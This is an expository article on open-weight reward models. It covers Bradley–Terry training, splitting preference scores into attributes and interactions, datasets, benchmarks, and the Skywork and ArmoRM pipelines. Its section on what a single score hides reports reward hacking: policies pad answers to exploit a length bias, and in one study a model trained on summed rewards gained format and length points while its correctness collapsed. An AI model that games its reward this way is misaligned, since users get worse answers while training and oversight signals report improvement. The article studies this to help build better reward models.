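# Open-weight reward models as testbeds for decomposing human preferences

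## What a reward model is and what it means to decompose a preference

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, meant to be higher for responses people would prefer. Developers train it on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one that a person (or sometimes another AI system) chose. They then train a chatbot to produce responses that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Several organisations have published the parameters of their reward models, so anyone can download, alter and retrain these "open-weight" models and read their internal states. Researchers use the smaller ones, from about 0.1 to 8 billion parameters, to study how much of a preference comes from correctness, safety, politeness or length, and whether these attributes simply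 add up or change one another's effects.

### From language model to score

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a hidden state for each, a list of a few thousand numbers. Ordinarily an output layer turns the last hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers remove that layer and attach a far smaller one, the reward head. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the standard form, where $h$ is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and response joined together:

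$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $w$ is a vector with the same number of entries as $h$, and $b$ is a single number. Everything about the response that affects the score must be encoded in $h$, which is why *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) calls the trained model's $h$ a "preference representation".

To get from scores to choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model: the probability that someone chooses response A over response B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the parameters under which the recorded choices are most probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows step by step that this amounts to minimising, on average over the pairs,

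$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2. The size of each correction depends on the factor $1 - \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. This factor is near 0 when the model confidently orders the pair correctly, one half at a tie, and close to 1 when the rejected response leads by a wide margin, so badly misordered pairs produce the largest corrections. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes the factor as largest for near-ties, which isn't quite right.

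When we substitute the head into the loss, the difference between the two rewards becomes $w \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$, and $b$ cancels. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) interpret this geometrically, treating a preference as a direction in the space of hidden states. The model predicts that people will choose whichever response lies further along that direction. Much of the work on decomposition starts from the fact that a direction can be written as a sum of other directions.

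### What the comparisons determine

The disappearance of $b$ is an example of a more general fact. Adding the same constant $c(x)$ to the rewards of all responses to a prompt $x$ leaves the differences between them unchanged. The predicted choices therefore stay the same, and no number of preference pairs can reveal $c(x)$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by such a function of the prompt. It adds that equivalent reward functions lead to the same optimal policy (the policy is the chatbot being trained) under the usual RLHF objective, which penalises drift from a reference model. OpenAI researchers used this freedom in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) to shift the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero.

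So a score of 3 for a proof and 1 for a recipe does not mean that the proof is the better answer. A reward model may well score some kinds of prompt systematically higher than others, but its training data does not require it to.

How often people choose one response over another determines the size of the difference between the two responses' rewards, provided the logistic function is the right link between scores and choices. Doubling every reward, for example, would turn a 73% preference into an 88% one. The usual test of a reward model is cruder. It counts the pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number wouldn't change that count.

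*ResponseRank* (2025) points out that differences in reward are meaningful only between items, or features of items, that similar training comparisons connect. Elsewhere, the score is extrapolation. People's choices also need not fit the Bradley–Terry form at all. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when no set of scores can reproduce the choice probabilities for the compared pairs, training converges on the scores whose Bradley–Terry predictions come closest to those probabilities in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between distributions. For example, if people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time and on equally many comparisons, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

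### Two meanings of "backbone"

Researchers use "backbone" for two things. In *AdaJudge* (2026), a reward model's backbone is the language model its developers started from. In this sense, the backbone of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used reward model, is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) reports that other leading 8-billion-parameter reward models adopted a Skywork reward model, already finished, as their backbone. Luo and colleagues complicate the terminology further by listing two finished reward models among their "base models" and then keeping the "backbone" fixed.

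The terms are clearer if "base model" means the starting language model and "frozen backbone" means a trained network whose weights researchers leave unchanged while they fit new heads to its hidden states. For example, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) froze the weights of an existing Bradley–Terry reward model and trained only a new linear layer to predict ratings of separate attributes.

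A new head can only reweight what is already in $h$, so what a decomposition can show depends partly on whether preference training has already shaped $h$, as it has in a finished reward model. If that training did not require the model to represent honesty and confidence separately, a head fitted afterwards may not be able to separate them. *OR Else* (2026) describes a reward model built instead on a plain language model, which has had no preference training. It puts a trainable network of about a million parameters on top of a frozen Llama-3.2-1B, so all the preference learning happens in the head.

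### Splitting the score into attributes

An attribute is a nameable property of a response, such as correctness, verbosity or safety. Write $a_k(x,y)$ for the amount of attribute $k$ in response $y$ to prompt $x$. To decompose a reward is to write it as

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \sum_k w_k\, a_k(x,y) + \text{interaction terms}$$

where each weight $w_k$ says how much the score changes per unit of its attribute, and where the interaction terms, such as $w_{12}\, a_1 a_2$, hold whatever the plain sum misses. (These weights belong to attributes. The head's $w$ is a vector over hidden-state coordinates, which have no names.) A model without interaction terms is additive.

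Suppose there are only two attributes, each present or absent, and a reward model gives four responses to one prompt these scores:

| Response | Reward | Sum of the separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither detailed nor polite | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed only | 1 | 1 |
| Polite only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Detailed and polite | 0.8 | 1.5 |

On its own, detail is worth 1 and politeness 0.5. Together they should bring 1.5, and they bring 0.8. Perhaps courtesies are welcome in a short reply and tiresome in a long one. The interaction is the gap between the two figures:

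$$0.8 - 1 - 0.5 + 0 = -0.7$$

The additive model therefore predicts the wrong choice between the detailed and polite response and the one that is only detailed. It gives the polite version an advantage of 0.5, which means people should choose it 62% of the time. The actual rewards differ by −0.2, which gives 45%. The additive model's estimate of politeness comes from short replies alone, but using all four scores doesn't fix the error. A least-squares fit to them puts politeness at 0.15, the average of +0.5 and −0.2, and the prediction becomes 54%, which is closer but still on the wrong side of 50%.

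The unknown constant $c(x)$ does not affect the contrast. Adding it to all four rewards gives $(0.8+c) - (1+c) - (0.5+c) + (0+c)$, which is still −0.7 because two of the constants are added and two are subtracted. The constants cancel only if the four responses answer the same prompt. With four different prompts, there are four unrelated constants, and the contrast mixes them with the interaction.

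The choice of scale is more troublesome. Rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 3, in the same order, give a contrast of $3 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 1$, so the attributes interact. Replacing each reward $r$ by $\log(1+r)$ gives 0, $\log 2$, $\log 2$ and $2\log 2$, and the contrast becomes zero. Both sets put the four responses in the same order, so a researcher who knows only the order can't tell whether the attributes interact. Under the logistic link, however, the best response beats a middling one 88% of the time with the original rewards and 67% with the logarithms. Using these frequencies to decide whether the attributes interact therefore depends on the logistic link being correct.

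In the politeness example, the effect changes sign, which is much better evidence of interaction than a contrast that merely differs from zero. Politeness raises the score of a short reply and lowers the score of a detailed one, and no rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can turn a rise into a fall. The example doesn't show whether real choices contain many interactions. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports a predictive gain of only 0.001 to 0.002 from pairwise interactions.

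All of this assumes that the attributes are named and measurable. Researchers who learn the components from data face another ambiguity. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) write each user's reward direction as $V w_u$, where the columns of $V$ are candidate directions shared by all users and $w_u$ holds one user's weights. For any invertible matrix $R$, replacing $V$ with $VR$ and $w_u$ with $R^{-1}w_u$ leaves every predicted choice unchanged. For example, one could replace a "detail" column and a "politeness" column with their sum and difference, adjust the weights, and fit the data equally well. Because the data determine only the product $V w_u$, researchers can interpret a user's overall direction, but they can't interpret the separate columns without a further requirement, such as orthogonality or sparsity.

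### Interaction and three things mistaken for it

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) credits its model's gains to "joint, nonlinear and context-dependent interactions" among features, but this phrase groups effects that need different tests.

Context dependence means that the weight of an attribute changes with the prompt. Wang and colleagues give the example of safety, which should count heavily when a prompt could easily draw out a harmful answer and hardly at all when a student wants help with mathematics. A small network in their model sets the weights based on the prompt. For any single prompt, the model then takes a plain weighted sum, so it has context dependence but no attribute interaction. Attribute interaction can also occur without context dependence, since the −0.7 above could be the same for every prompt.

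Carelessly pooling responses from different prompts can make an attribute whose effect depends on the prompt look like one that interacts with another attribute, or the reverse. Suppose politeness helps in customer-service prompts and hurts in programming prompts, and most of the detailed answers are about programming. A researcher who pools all the responses will find that politeness helps short answers and hurts detailed ones, and may report an interaction between politeness and detail that doesn't exist for any prompt. Comparing the four kinds of response (polite or not, short or detailed) within one prompt avoids this mistake.

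Two attributes are entangled when they are correlated, in the data or in the model's hidden states, so that their effects are hard to separate. Wang and colleagues found that most of their attribute scores were highly correlated with verbosity, and subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each so that the correlation on a reference dataset was zero. In the extreme case, every response is either both detailed and polite or neither. The data then contain only two rows of the table, with rewards 0 and 0.8, and the 0.8 could come entirely from detail, entirely from politeness, or from both and their interaction ($1 + 0.5 - 0.7$). Entanglement doesn't imply an interaction, but it can make one impossible to detect, because measuring an interaction requires all four rows.

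Interference occurs when training a model for one objective makes it worse at another because both use the same parameters or internal features. For example, a developer might train a reward model further on safety comparisons and find that it now misjudges factual correctness more often. Safety and correctness may have contributed additively to the score both before and after this training. The developer therefore can't detect interference from one finished model's scores, and has to compare the model before and after the training or compare separate training runs.

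### What a single score hides

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes two answers to a medical question, one cautious and open about its uncertainty, the other shorter but missing a critical caveat. The rater chooses the cautious one. The label does not record how much the rater valued caution, how much they valued brevity, or how they would have judged two longer answers. A reward model has to infer all that from many such labels, and it too returns only one number. If the labels come from people with different tastes, the number also blends those tastes.

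Blending several qualities into one score may do little damage while the reward model scores ordinary responses. Wang and colleagues imagine a score determined 40% by helpfulness and 60% by length. If longer answers also tend to be more helpful in the test data, such a model can pick the right winner most of the time, and its accuracy will not reveal the problem. But a policy trained against the model produces new responses and drifts towards whatever raises the score most easily. Padding an answer is easier than improving it, so the correlation between length and helpfulness breaks down.

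Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, where they could see each component of the reward. They trained models on mathematics using the equally weighted sum of three rewards, for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. A response that earns only the point for correctness therefore gets the same total as one that earns only the point for format. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the correctness reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. By the end of training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, averaged 37.5% on three mathematics benchmarks, down from 55.9% before training. DeepSeek-Math-7B, a weaker starting model, improved from 8.5% to 15.9% under the same fixed weights, so the collapse isn't inevitable. None of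 the three rewards was faulty, and the researchers could diagnose the collapse only because they had logged each one separately, a record that a standard reward model doesn't provide.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in a weighted sum, a response that fails a critical criterion can make up the lost reward on easier ones. One alternative it considers is to give credit for a group of criteria only when all of them are met. For two criteria, the reward would then be 1 if both are met and 0 otherwise. The contrast would be 1, and the reward would consist only of an interaction term. A designer who wants correctness to be indispensable needs a non-additive reward.

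Scoring attributes separately can also help if the attribute scores are good. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that, in experiments with the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B-it, adding attribute scores to a single-score reward model reduced this kind of exploitation on prompts unlike the training data. But one of the paper's multi-attribute baselines was worse than a single-score model at picking the best of several sampled responses, which the paper puts down to weak attribute scores.

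## Which open reward models researchers use and how they were trained

Most of the open reward models used repeatedly in decomposition studies have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most were built on Meta's Llama language models. Skywork AI, part of the technology company Kunlun, released two series. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, trained on about 80,000 preference pairs, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, trained on 26 million. Other researchers have since compared these models with their rivals. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test for reward models, and *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) examines whether scores stay useful for comparing answers to different prompts.

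| Model | Base model | Size | Training data | Objective | Year | Later studies that score it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | About 77,000 curated pairs | Bradley–Terry | 2024 | Liu and colleagues (2025); Modrzejewski and Radzikowski |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3; Llama 3.1 and 3.2 Instruct | 0.6B to 8B | 26 million curated pairs | Bradley–Terry | 2025 | Malik and colleagues; Modrzejewski and Radzikowski |
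| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | Llama 3 8B | 8B | Attribute ratings, including HelpSteer | Regression on ratings, then prompt-dependent weights | 2024 | Liu and colleagues (2025); Modrzejewski and Radzikowski |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | Attribute ratings, including HelpSteer2 | Regression on ratings | 2024 | Malik and colleagues; Modrzejewski and Radzikowski |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | HelpSteer2 | Bradley–Terry combined with regression | 2024 | Liu and colleagues (2025); Modrzejewski and Radzikowski |

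Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM by putting attribute heads on a frozen backbone. Researchers mostly use INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward as large models to compare with smaller ones. The GRM models, some of which are built on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma, are trained with regularisation on their hidden states to improve generalisation. Some studies also use Eurus-RM-7B or OpenAssistant's reward model, which is built on DeBERTa, a text encoder with a few hundred million parameters.

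### Whose choices the data records

In some datasets called "human preference data", people made few of the choices. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers compared pairs of assistant responses for helpfulness and, in a separate set, for harmfulness. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated responses from many language models. Many developers have used Preference 700K, which combines these two datasets with six others. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of its labels.

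NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 prompts, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users shared online, with two responses to each. Human annotators rated every response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, which makes the dataset well suited to work on attributes. Each published rating is the rounded mean of the three annotations that agree best, out of three to five. This makes the ratings more stable but discards some of the disagreement needed to study individual tastes. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate a single annotator's reliability at between 0.48 and 0.78, depending on the method (1 would mean no noise). In the original HelpSteer of 2023, one annotator rated each response. HelpSteer3, from 2025, contains human preferences on a wider range of tasks, including code and prompts in several languages.

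### What the benchmarks measure

Developers usually report a reward model's score on RewardBench. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark as 2,985 preference pairs from 23 datasets, in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The overall score is the average of the model's accuracies in the four categories, and random guessing gives 50%.

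RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the style and length of the responses. In an easy pair the correct response also has the richer formatting, in a normal pair the styles match, and in a hard pair the incorrect response looks better. Accuracies from Liu and colleagues (2025) show how much this matters:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 |
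| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 94.3% on RewardBench but does worse than chance on the hard pairs, so its scores probably have a large style component. The 8-billion-parameter v0.2 model does slightly worse on easy pairs than on normal ones, which a simple preference for rich formatting can't explain.

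RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions people asked chatbots, so developers are less likely to have trained on them. For most prompts, the model must pick the one correct response out of four, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. The six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (whether the response answers the question asked) and ties.

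The ties domain uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one. Unlike most tests, this one also uses the size of reward differences, giving credit when the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If red gets 2.0, green 1.5 and brown 0.2, the model meets both criteria, because red and green both score above brown, and the 1.3 gap between green and brown is larger than the 0.5 gap between red and green.

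By 2025, researchers could no longer tell much about a model from a high RewardBench score. Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 31 leading open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on newer benchmarks variously rose, fell or stayed the same. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench matched less closely for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves, which suggests that those developers had been tuning to the first version.

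Malik and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.97 between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 scores across 17 of their own models. Those models' RewardBench 2 scores range from 6 to 73 because they deliberately trained a few on reversed labels, and almost any two sensible tests will rank models that far apart in a similar order. The two benchmarks' rankings differ among models that are all fairly good, which are the ones researchers have to choose between.

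A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will work well in training. Malik and colleagues trained one chatbot, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. The chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tasks beforehand. A reward model that scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 raised that average only to 54.5, while one that scored 55.6 raised it to 60.7. The lower-scoring reward model had started from the same checkpoint as the chatbot, and its training prompts matched those used to train the chatbot. The higher-scoring one had started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Benchmark scores did predict how well reward models picked the best of 16 responses, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 models.

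### Skywork-Reward: a student of ArmoRM

Liu and colleagues began the first Skywork recipe with about 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets. About 93% of the pairs came from the Magpie collection, in which language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. ArmoRM had scored five responses to each Magpie prompt, and the highest-scoring response became "chosen" and the lowest-scoring "rejected".

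To reduce this collection, the researchers ranked the Magpie pairs by the average of their two ArmoRM scores. They kept the top 30% of the mathematics pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and 10% of everything else, so mathematics makes up half of the remaining Magpie pairs. ArmoRM had often rated responses by an 8-billion-parameter Llama above those by 70-billion-parameter models. The researchers took this for a bias and manually subtracted 0.1 or 0.05 from some scores to restore the order they expected. This affected which pairs were kept but not which response in a pair counted as better, because both responses came from the same model and got the same deduction.

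For safety, they turned the WildGuardMix dataset into pairs by preferring a refusal when the prompt is harmful and an answer when it is benign. On their internal validation set, training on all the adversarial prompts caused interference, lowering general preference accuracy more than it improved safety. They then kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of the model already ordered correctly, which improved safety with almost no loss elsewhere. From HelpSteer2 they took the pairs in which annotators had rated the chosen response more helpful. The rest came from OffsetBias, whose rejected responses look well written but contain specific errors.

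The final collection has 81,973 pairs. ArmoRM's scores determined the preferred response in 59,539 of them (73%), and GPT-4's judgments determined it in another 10%. Human judgments account for the remaining 17% if we count the safety pairs, for which people labeled refusals and harmfulness and a rule then chose the preferred response from those labels. A study that decomposes this model's preferences is therefore mostly decomposing those of ArmoRM, another reward model.

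The researchers added a randomly initialised reward head to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained all the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss. They used batches of 128 pairs and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ with cosine decay, and trained for two epochs, or roughly 1,280 updates. The resulting model scored 92.5 on RewardBench. The same base model scored 91.8 when trained on the unfiltered 378,000 pairs and 86.9 when trained on Preference 700K. Most of the advantage over Preference 700K was in the Chat Hard category, where accuracy was 87.3% compared with 67.3%.

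They also tried seven other losses on the 27-billion-parameter version. Bradley–Terry scored highest at 93.8, but a version with a temperature scored 93.7 and focal loss, which gives extra weight to difficult pairs, scored 93.6. On a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs, these differences amount to a handful of items. Cross-entropy did clearly worse, at 87.6. It pushes the reward for every chosen response above zero and for every rejected one below zero, whatever the prompt, so it constrains the per-prompt constant $c(x)$ that Bradley–Terry leaves free. That constraint may explain the lower score, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

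The researchers made version 0.2 because RewardBench's maintainers found that some of the training prompts overlapped with the benchmark's. They removed the offending pairs from one Magpie subset, which cut the number of matching prompts from 5,402 to 445 and left about 77,000 pairs. The RewardBench score unexpectedly rose, from 92.5 to 93.1 at 8 billion parameters and from 93.8 to 94.3 at 27 billion. The researchers guess that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's, but they didn't check this systematically. Preference 700K has the same problem on a larger scale, with 15,349 matching prompts.

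### Skywork-Reward-V2: people guide, models label

For the second series, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and tried to decide which labels to trust. In the first stage, a language model annotated each pair with the kind of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, which qualities a user would want in a response, and a guideline for judging that pair. Human annotators then checked a small set of pairs, starting from the v0.2 data. They could use search engines and language models, and had to search when a judgement depended on facts, but they made the final decisions themselves.

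The team trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled and tested it on those that people had verified. Its mistakes determined what to label next. For each verified pair, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the human choice. The system retrieved similar unverified pairs, and their number $k$ depended on $p$:

$$k = 8 \ \text{ if } p \le 0.5, \qquad k = \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil \ \text{ if } p > 0.5$$

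A misjudged pair therefore brought in eight new pairs, a pair at 0.6 brought in four, and a pair at 0.9 brought in one. Several language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples that people had judged. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human annotators. If the best reward model so far agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair could be kept. If it disagreed, language models judged the pair again. A separate reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check, which about 5 million pairs passed without fresh labels. In the end, 26 million pairs remained. The team trained seven models on them with the Bradley–Terry loss, using Qwen3 bases from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and Llama bases from 1 to 8 billion. They also trained an eighth, experimental model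 that added discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

Curation mattered more than volume. In an earlier version of the pipeline, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the starting data. In an experiment on the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points. Human annotation helped more, and the gain grew with the information and tools annotators had. The score rose by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also saw the machine-written attributes and guidelines, and by 3.2 under the full protocol with search and other tools.

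Those last figures are encouraging for accuracy, but the way the data was labelled and filtered makes V2 slightly harder to use for studying decomposition. The annotators who produced the best labels had read a language model's list of desirable qualities before they chose. If a researcher finds that V2's scores separate neatly into such qualities, that may be partly because of the list. The second stage also favours pairs whose labels match an existing reward model's scores, which probably removes some unusual but sincere preferences along with the errors.

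### Starting model, data and epochs

Published reward models differ in so many ways that comparing them shows little about any single training choice. Ahrabian and colleagues kept the training method fixed and varied the starting model. They trained 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters for one epoch on human preferences from HelpSteer2, chose the learning rate separately for each, and compared the results on RewardBench. They repeated this with regression on HelpSteer2's attribute ratings. In each size group, the best alternative beat the usual Llama choice by a relative 3% to 14%. The Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families consistently beat it. The size groups are wide (one includes every model under 3 billion parameters), so some of the gap may reflect size.

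Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models and varied the data as well. The Tulu mixture has 270,000 pairs with labels from GPT-4o, and the Skywork mixture is the 80,000-pair collection described above. Their best RewardBench 2 averages for three of the starting models were:

| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
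| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |

On either mixture alone, Llama beats Qwen by about 6 points. On both together Qwen is half a point ahead. So there may be no such thing as the best base model apart from the data, and a 14% gap measured on HelpSteer2 needn't carry over to another dataset. (Each cell shows the best of several runs, which flatters combinations with more runs behind them.)

Reward models with the same architecture, the same base model and nearly the same average score can still differ a great deal in what they detect. Starting from Llama, the model trained on the Tulu data scored 75.4% on factuality and 76.2% on focus, while the one trained on the Skywork data scored 62.5% and 92.3%. A decomposition of either model therefore partly describes its training data.

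The starting model's earlier training also affects the reward model. Malik and colleagues reached 64.9 when they started from the raw Llama 3.1 8B, before any chat training, and 72.8 when they started from the Instruct version. Ahrabian and colleagues saw a larger effect on RewardBench, from 72.9 for the raw model to 84.2 for a version fine-tuned on example conversations. The two teams got different results when the starting model also had preference training after that fine-tuning. This lowered Ahrabian and colleagues' results by 3% to 5%. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, the average rose slightly, from 68.2 to 68.7, while safety fell from 89.8% to 86.0%. The teams used different data and benchmarks, and either could account for the difference.

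Developers have traditionally trained reward models for a single epoch, for fear of overfitting. Malik and colleagues found that a second epoch often helps if the learning rate is low. With Tulu 3 8B SFT and the Tulu data, the averages after one, two and three epochs were as follows:

| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
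| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

At the highest learning rate, each extra epoch makes the model worse. Skywork trained for two epochs at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, which is within the range that worked.

### Bradley–Terry or regression

ArmoRM and URM learned from ratings of single responses, and the Skywork models learned from comparisons. Comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't determine the prompt-dependent offset $c(x)$, so the resulting scores may not be comparable across prompts. Suppose annotators rate two responses to one prompt 4 and 3, and two responses to another prompt 1 and 0. A Bradley–Terry model could score the first pair 1 and 0 and the second pair 3 and 2. It orders both pairs correctly, and training doesn't penalize it for scoring the second pair higher. If someone then uses its scores to keep the best two of the four responses, they will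 keep the two that annotators rated lowest.

Regression on ratings rules this out. For $n$ responses to one prompt, let $r_j$ be the reward of response $j$, $h_j$ its human rating and $e_j = r_j - h_j$ the error. The usual squared-error loss then splits in two:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar{e})^2 + (\bar{r} - \bar{h})^2$$

The first term concerns only differences between responses to the same prompt. The second ties the prompt's average reward to its average rating, which fixes $c(x)$.

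Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to test what the second term contributes. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each, in three versions: with the correct averages, with averages shuffled between prompts, and without the second term. They then used each model to select the top 30% of responses from a pool covering 1,123 new prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the responses selected by the version with correct averages had a mean helpfulness 0.118 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those selected without the second term. Yet the version without the term ordered responses to the same prompt slightly better, with 76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%, so it would score higher on a benchmark of pairs despite selecting less helpful responses from the pool. The 0.6-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern.

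They also compared regression with Bradley–Terry directly, on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2. At 1.7 billion parameters, the two were almost equal on held-out pairs, at 0.745 and 0.748. But the responses that the regression model selected from a mixed pool had ratings 0.180 points higher. Removing the anchored averages from the regression loss reduced this advantage by only 0.060 points, so they account for about a third of it. The rest may come from the size of the rating differences, which plain Bradley–Terry training ignores.

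Released Bradley–Terry models have evidently still learned, to some extent, to score good prompts higher. For six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three of each kind, the researchers estimated each prompt's average reward from separately generated responses and subtracted it, which left the order of responses within each prompt unchanged. The selected responses got worse for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points, and the two Skywork models lost the most.

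This makes raw scores risky to use for decomposition. On HelpSteer2's validation set, between 34% and 64% of the variation in the six models' scores is between prompts, while almost none of the variation in the human ratings is. A researcher who regresses raw scores on attributes across many prompts is therefore largely explaining variation that is absent from the human ratings of the same responses. Comparing responses to the same prompt avoids this problem for either kind of model.

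### Reward models that write first

A generative reward model is a language model that judges responses in words. It usually writes a critique or works through the problem before giving a verdict or rating. This lets it check a calculation step by step, unlike a model that returns a score in a single pass.

In 2025 comparisons, the best small score-only models remained competitive with language models used as judges. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues ranked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B first with 84.1, ahead of LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter judge, at 82.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5. Gemini beat the Skywork model on mathematics, 89.8 to 77.6. On JudgeBench, a set of hard problems where one response is objectively right, Liu and colleagues (2025) report 80.0 for the Skywork model and 86.2 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its highest effort. The Skywork model scored higher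 on knowledge (76.6 to 67.5) but much lower on reasoning (75.5 to 89.8) and coding (78.6 to 100). General language models have improved a lot since those tests, so these results are not a reliable guide to the current ranking.

*Poolwise* more recently compared models on helpfulness by having each select the top 30% of HelpSteer's validation responses. The responses selected by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 had mean ratings of 3.23 and 3.26, and the means for the six open reward models ranged from 3.20 to 3.33. Random selection gave 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves would have given 3.73. On this task, a score-only model from 2024 does as well as a strong closed model from 2026. However, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked the Claude models for a single digit ten times and averaged the results, without letting them write critiques, which generative judges are good at.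 Two of the six open models also had HelpSteer's ratings in their training data.

Researchers who decompose preferences have a reason to keep using score-only models even if generative models come to perform better, because they can split a score exactly into contributions from different directions in the hidden state. The reasons given in a generative model's written critique may not be the ones that produced its verdict.

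### Why agreement between these models proves little

When several reward models all reward length, they can't safely be counted as separate confirmations, because many reward models share a base model or have similar training data. Ahrabian and colleagues found that more than half of the top 30 RewardBench entries in December 2024 started from a Llama 3 model. Liu and colleagues (2025) traced 16 of the top 20 directly or indirectly to a common base model, or to very similar training data.

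The models in the table are even more closely linked. ArmoRM labelled 73% of the original Skywork pairs. Skywork's v0.2 data then became the starting point for V2, and Liu and colleagues list the developers of URM and GRM among those who adopted their dataset. If ArmoRM has a bias towards long answers, these later models could inherit it even if no person ever expressed that preference. Malik and colleagues found that reward models also slightly favour text written by the language model they started from, so reward models with the same base model share this bias too.

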